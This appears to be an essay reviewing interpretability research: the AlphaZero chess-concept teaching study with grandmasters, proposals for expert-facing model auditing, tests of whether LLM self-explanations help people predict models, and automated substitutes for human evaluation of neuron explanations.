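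The next filter was for novelty. The researchers tried to rebuild each concept's weights from patterns in the network's activations, once using human games and once using AlphaZero's own games. They kept the concept only if AlphaZero's games consistently gave the better match, which removed 27.1% of the concepts that had passed the first filter. Out of 10,000 candidates, 240 would pass the first filter and about 175 would pass both. A concept that people knew but seldom used in their games could still pass the novelty filter.

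Each grandmaster worked on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept. They first tried to solve the puzzles without help. They then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's moves and the continuations it had calculated. Finally, they tried to solve new puzzles on the same concepts. The researchers never told them which concept a puzzle belonged to, and counted an answer as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

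| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together, the players went from solving 13 of 52 puzzles (25%) to solving 24 of 51 (47%). That is a large gain for people already among the best in the world. The gain varied a lot between players, and the fourth solved only one more puzzle than before. Performance improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

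On average, the players solved 0.85 more puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues give a standard error of 0.12, which looks too small. If each concept's score changed by a whole number of puzzles, with eight rising, two falling and three staying the same, the usual formula gives a standard error of at least 0.3. A gain of 0.85 would still be unlikely to come from chance alone, but it is less certain than the published figure suggests.

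Results from four grandmasters are enough to show that some people can probably learn something rare in human play from a superhuman network, but not how often this works or whether ordinary players could do it. Each grandmaster studied different concepts, so nobody knows whether a concept that one learned could be taught to another.

The study's biggest weakness is that it had no human control group. The players may have learned only that the answers tended to be strange, and looked harder for strange moves the second time. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, but think top players are less susceptible because they already look for such moves. A second group of grandmasters could have studied random positions from AlphaZero's games, a comparison the researchers did make with the student networks.

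One puzzle shows what there was to learn. The grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a sensible square. AlphaZero instead moved it two squares further, tempting Black to chase it away with a pawn, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The only lasting difference is that Black's pawn has moved, which weakens the king. A few moves later, White can give up the queen for a knight and a bishop. White is better after this sacrifice because the pawn has moved, and would be lost if it had not.

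A player who grasps this can say why the odd bishop move is good and what would make it bad, which is the kind of ability Hills requires for understanding. But the players were asked only for the best move, and the grandmaster who studied this concept solved two of four puzzles afterwards, up from none. The researchers find the concept hard to put into words and say that people may not see what its examples have in common. The players may therefore have learned to recognise certain positions without being able to explain what they had recognised. They also learned about chess rather than the network, since they could predict more of AlphaZero's moves but could not explain how its layers produce them.

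The filters make it risky to generalise from this success. The study covers only concepts that another network could learn from examples, so it doesn't show whether people could learn any of the candidates the researchers discarded.

People can also learn from a superhuman program without anyone looking inside it. Bau Lab's course notes, *Week 10*, describe a 2023 study of 5.8 million moves by professional Go players between 1950 and 2021. After the program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, the players made better decisions and tried more moves that no professional had played before. The study can't prove that AlphaGo caused the change, but it makes the chess study's lack of a control group more important, because the grandmasters might have learned just as much from a selection of AlphaZero's best games.

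### Helping an expert find the mistake

A doctor using a diagnostic model may not need to know how its network works, but does need to notice when the model is wrong. Barez's research agenda, *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control* (Oxford, January 2026), makes this the test of a good explanation: "does it enable the expert to identify when something is wrong?" It describes a system that would explain a model's decision in the expert's terms, then correct the model if the expert objected.

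In one of his examples, the system explains that a model linked a patient's tiredness to iron deficiency because iron deficiency is common at the patient's age. The doctor knows that this patient belongs to a small group in which iron deficiency presents differently. The explanation only has to reveal the model's assumption, which the doctor can judge without learning anything about neurons.

Barez objects to treating interpretability as a prediction problem, which he thinks Predictive Concept Decoders and activation oracles do. He argues that a system trained to answer questions accurately might produce explanations that sound correct but don't help an expert catch errors. He would rather judge explanations by whether they help experts find mistakes and whether the resulting corrections work.

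Researchers who train such systems could reply that finding errors also depends on prediction. A system that reliably predicts when a model has relied on a patient's age gives the doctor what they need, so the disagreement may mainly be about which questions to train on. Barez's design also includes an "investigator", a system much like an activation oracle. He accepts that his approach is somewhat less general, and regards the two as complementary.

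The other side has a stronger reply when the model makes better decisions than the expert. A grandmaster might well have marked that bishop move in AlphaZero's play as a mistake. In such cases, Barez's test would favour explanations that led the expert to reject a good decision. Researchers can score a prediction even when no one knows the right decision.

One of Barez's medical examples shows how this could happen even on a familiar subject. A patient has a cough and shortness of breath after a long flight, and a model diagnoses a lung infection. The system reports that the model gave too little weight to the flight and to jet lag, and that its diagnosis was too pessimistic. But breathlessness after a long flight can be a sign of a blood clot in the lung, a medical emergency. A doctor who followed the explanation and tried to correct the model might push it towards a more dangerous answer.

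His method of correction might also hide a factor's influence without removing it. Suppose a doctor learns that hair colour influenced a recommendation about surgery and asks the system to remove its influence. The system changes the model's weights until the investigator answers "No" when asked whether hair colour matters. In Barez's example, it then verifies the change by asking the same investigator the same question on test cases. But the new weights might only prevent the investigator from detecting the influence of hair colour. A much better check would be to change the hair colour in patients' records and see whether the recommendation changes. Barez does plan to use interventions to test whether explanations are faithful.

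He also plans to measure how many known errors experts catch with an explanation, compared with no explanation or with the model's account of its own reasoning. He would count how often experts reject correct predictions too. This second count is essential because an explanation can help experts catch more errors but make their judgments less accurate overall. Suppose a model makes 100 predictions and 20 are wrong. Without an explanation, a doctor catches 8 of the wrong ones and rejects 4 of the 80 correct ones, and so judges 84 predictions correctly. With an explanation, the doctor catches 14 errors but rejects 16 correct predictions, and so judges only 78 correctly.

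Barez presents all this as a proposal and reports no results. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, May 2026), also a position paper, argues more broadly that interpretability research should be judged by the decisions and improvements it leads to outside the field. It cites the chess study as one case in which researchers both proposed a concrete use and tested it. It also mentions a benchmark in which prompting or retraining a language model often controlled its behaviour better than interpretability methods did. People who want to correct a model may therefore not need an explanation of its internals.

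### Do explanations help people predict a model?

Hong and Roth (2026) tested this directly with language models that explain their own answers. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, they showed people a yes-or-no question, a model's answer and a related question. For example, "Could a cheetah outrun a car?" might be paired with a question about a sports car. People had to predict the model's answer to the related question, whatever they thought the right answer was, first without and then with the model's explanation of its first answer. The human part of the study used GPT-4's explanations for 50 questions, each with seven related questions.

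The explanations improved people's predictions, though the size of the gain depended strongly on how the researchers had produced the related questions. But GPT-4 wrote the explanations without access to a description of its internals, and earlier research suggests that such explanations often don't match how a model reached its answer.

An explanation can be useful for prediction without being faithful. Suppose GPT-4 writes that a cheetah couldn't outrun a car because cars can go faster than 70 miles an hour. A reader can predict that it will give the same answer for a sports car, even if its answer came from a partly memorized list of animal facts. The reader has learned something true about GPT-4's usual answers, but might be badly wrong about what would happen if someone changed its network. Nadia could likewise predict the circuit's usual output without knowing how it worked.

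Researchers who test a teaching method should have to report not only its average result but also its failures, such as the two chess concepts on which players did worse after studying AlphaZero's moves. A person who has learned something false may be worse off than one who knows they have learned nothing.

In experiments on single neurons, people have usually had an easier task, which is to rate an explanation rather than use it. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* that earlier studies only asked people whether an explanation matched the inputs that activated a neuron most strongly. An explanation that is too narrow, like "words for medical staff" in the earlier example, could pass this test. Oikarinen and colleagues instead estimate how well an explanation describes the neuron across all inputs. Because individual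 ratings are noisy, they also developed a statistical method of combining them that needs only about a fifth as many ratings for the same accuracy. This makes the fairer test practical, but people still only rate the explanations.

Such tests still take a lot of people's time. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes a study that began with 21 people and covered just two latents from an image model, one for leafless branches and one for bodies of water. Among other tasks, participants looked at five images that strongly activated each latent and worked out what it responded to. The tasks took them 25 minutes on average.

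The researchers also left out participants whose descriptions of both latents were missing or very vague. Some of these people were probably not trying, but others may have looked carefully and found nothing they could describe. Leaving them out could make the latents seem easier to understand than they are.

### Replacing the people who judge explanations

Because people are slow and expensive, researchers have looked for machines to replace them in these tests. *Measuring Mechanistic Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024) describes the goal of understanding a network as "inherently human-centric", since people should end up understanding it better. It then introduces a score for image networks that needs no people.

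The score is based on a test that earlier researchers had given to people. A participant sees one set of images that strongly activate a unit of the network and another set that hardly activate it, then decides which of two new images activates the unit more. In the automated version, a program measures how similar each new image is to each set. Suppose image A has an average similarity of 0.7 to the strong set and 0.3 to the weak set, while image B has 0.5 and 0.4. The difference is 0.4 for A and 0.1 for B, so the program gives A the higher probability of being the right choice. The unit's score is the average probability that the program gives to the right choice over 20 such tasks.

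This measure's scores closely matched human scores. The correlation was 0.98 when Zimmermann and colleagues averaged over the units in each model, and 0.80 for single units. Even a perfect measure would have reached only about 0.82 for single units, because the human scores were averages over only about 30 people and therefore noisy.

The researchers also made predictions in advance. For each of two models, they picked the 42 untested units with the highest machine scores and the 42 with the lowest, and recruited 236 new participants. The participants found the first group easy and the second group hard, and scored close to what was predicted. This is much better evidence that a machine can substitute for human participants than a correlation in old data.

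It let the team score more than 70 million units in 835 models, and scoring them with human participants would have cost over a billion dollars. More accurate models tended to have less interpretable units. This finding fits poorly with Cammarata's view that bigger models are easier to read, although accuracy isn't the same as size and the two measures of interpretability differ.

The machine score estimates how well people would do on the test, but nobody has taken it for nearly all of the 70 million units. A good score therefore means that a unit is probably easy to understand, but not that anyone understands it. The test also uses only the images that activate a unit most and least, so it has the weakness that Oikarinen and colleagues found in earlier human studies.

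Language models are a less settled substitute for people. Kim and colleagues suggest using them while developing a tutor, because real users are expensive and vary so much. But Hong and Roth found that the measured benefit of an explanation depends on which model plays the user. Explanations raised a weaker model's accuracy by about 0.31 on average and a stronger model's by about 0.15, because the stronger model could already predict many of the answers without help. These averages don't measure how much a particular person would gain.

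A language model may also be able to use explanations that most people can't. *SAEExplainer* (2026) describes an AI interpreter that learns from how strongly a feature responds to text written from the interpreter's explanations. An older explanation of one feature mentioned web development in general, and text written from it didn't activate the feature at all. The new explanation named the Dart programming language and several of its components, and text written from it activated the feature more strongly than any example on record. The new explanation is more accurate, and a Dart programmer could use it straight away. Many other readers would find the older one easier to understand, but they would learn nothing true about the feature from it.

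Substitutes for human tests become riskier once developers train networks to score well on them. Zimmermann and colleagues hope their score will help people build more interpretable networks, because "what we can measure at scale, we can optimize". But they compared the score with human results on networks that nobody had trained to score well. A network trained for a high score might learn units whose most strongly activating images are rated as similar by the program but not by a person, or units that respond to something quite different in images that activate them less. Developers who train on the score would have to repeat the human test on the new networks to know whether the score still tracks what people understand.
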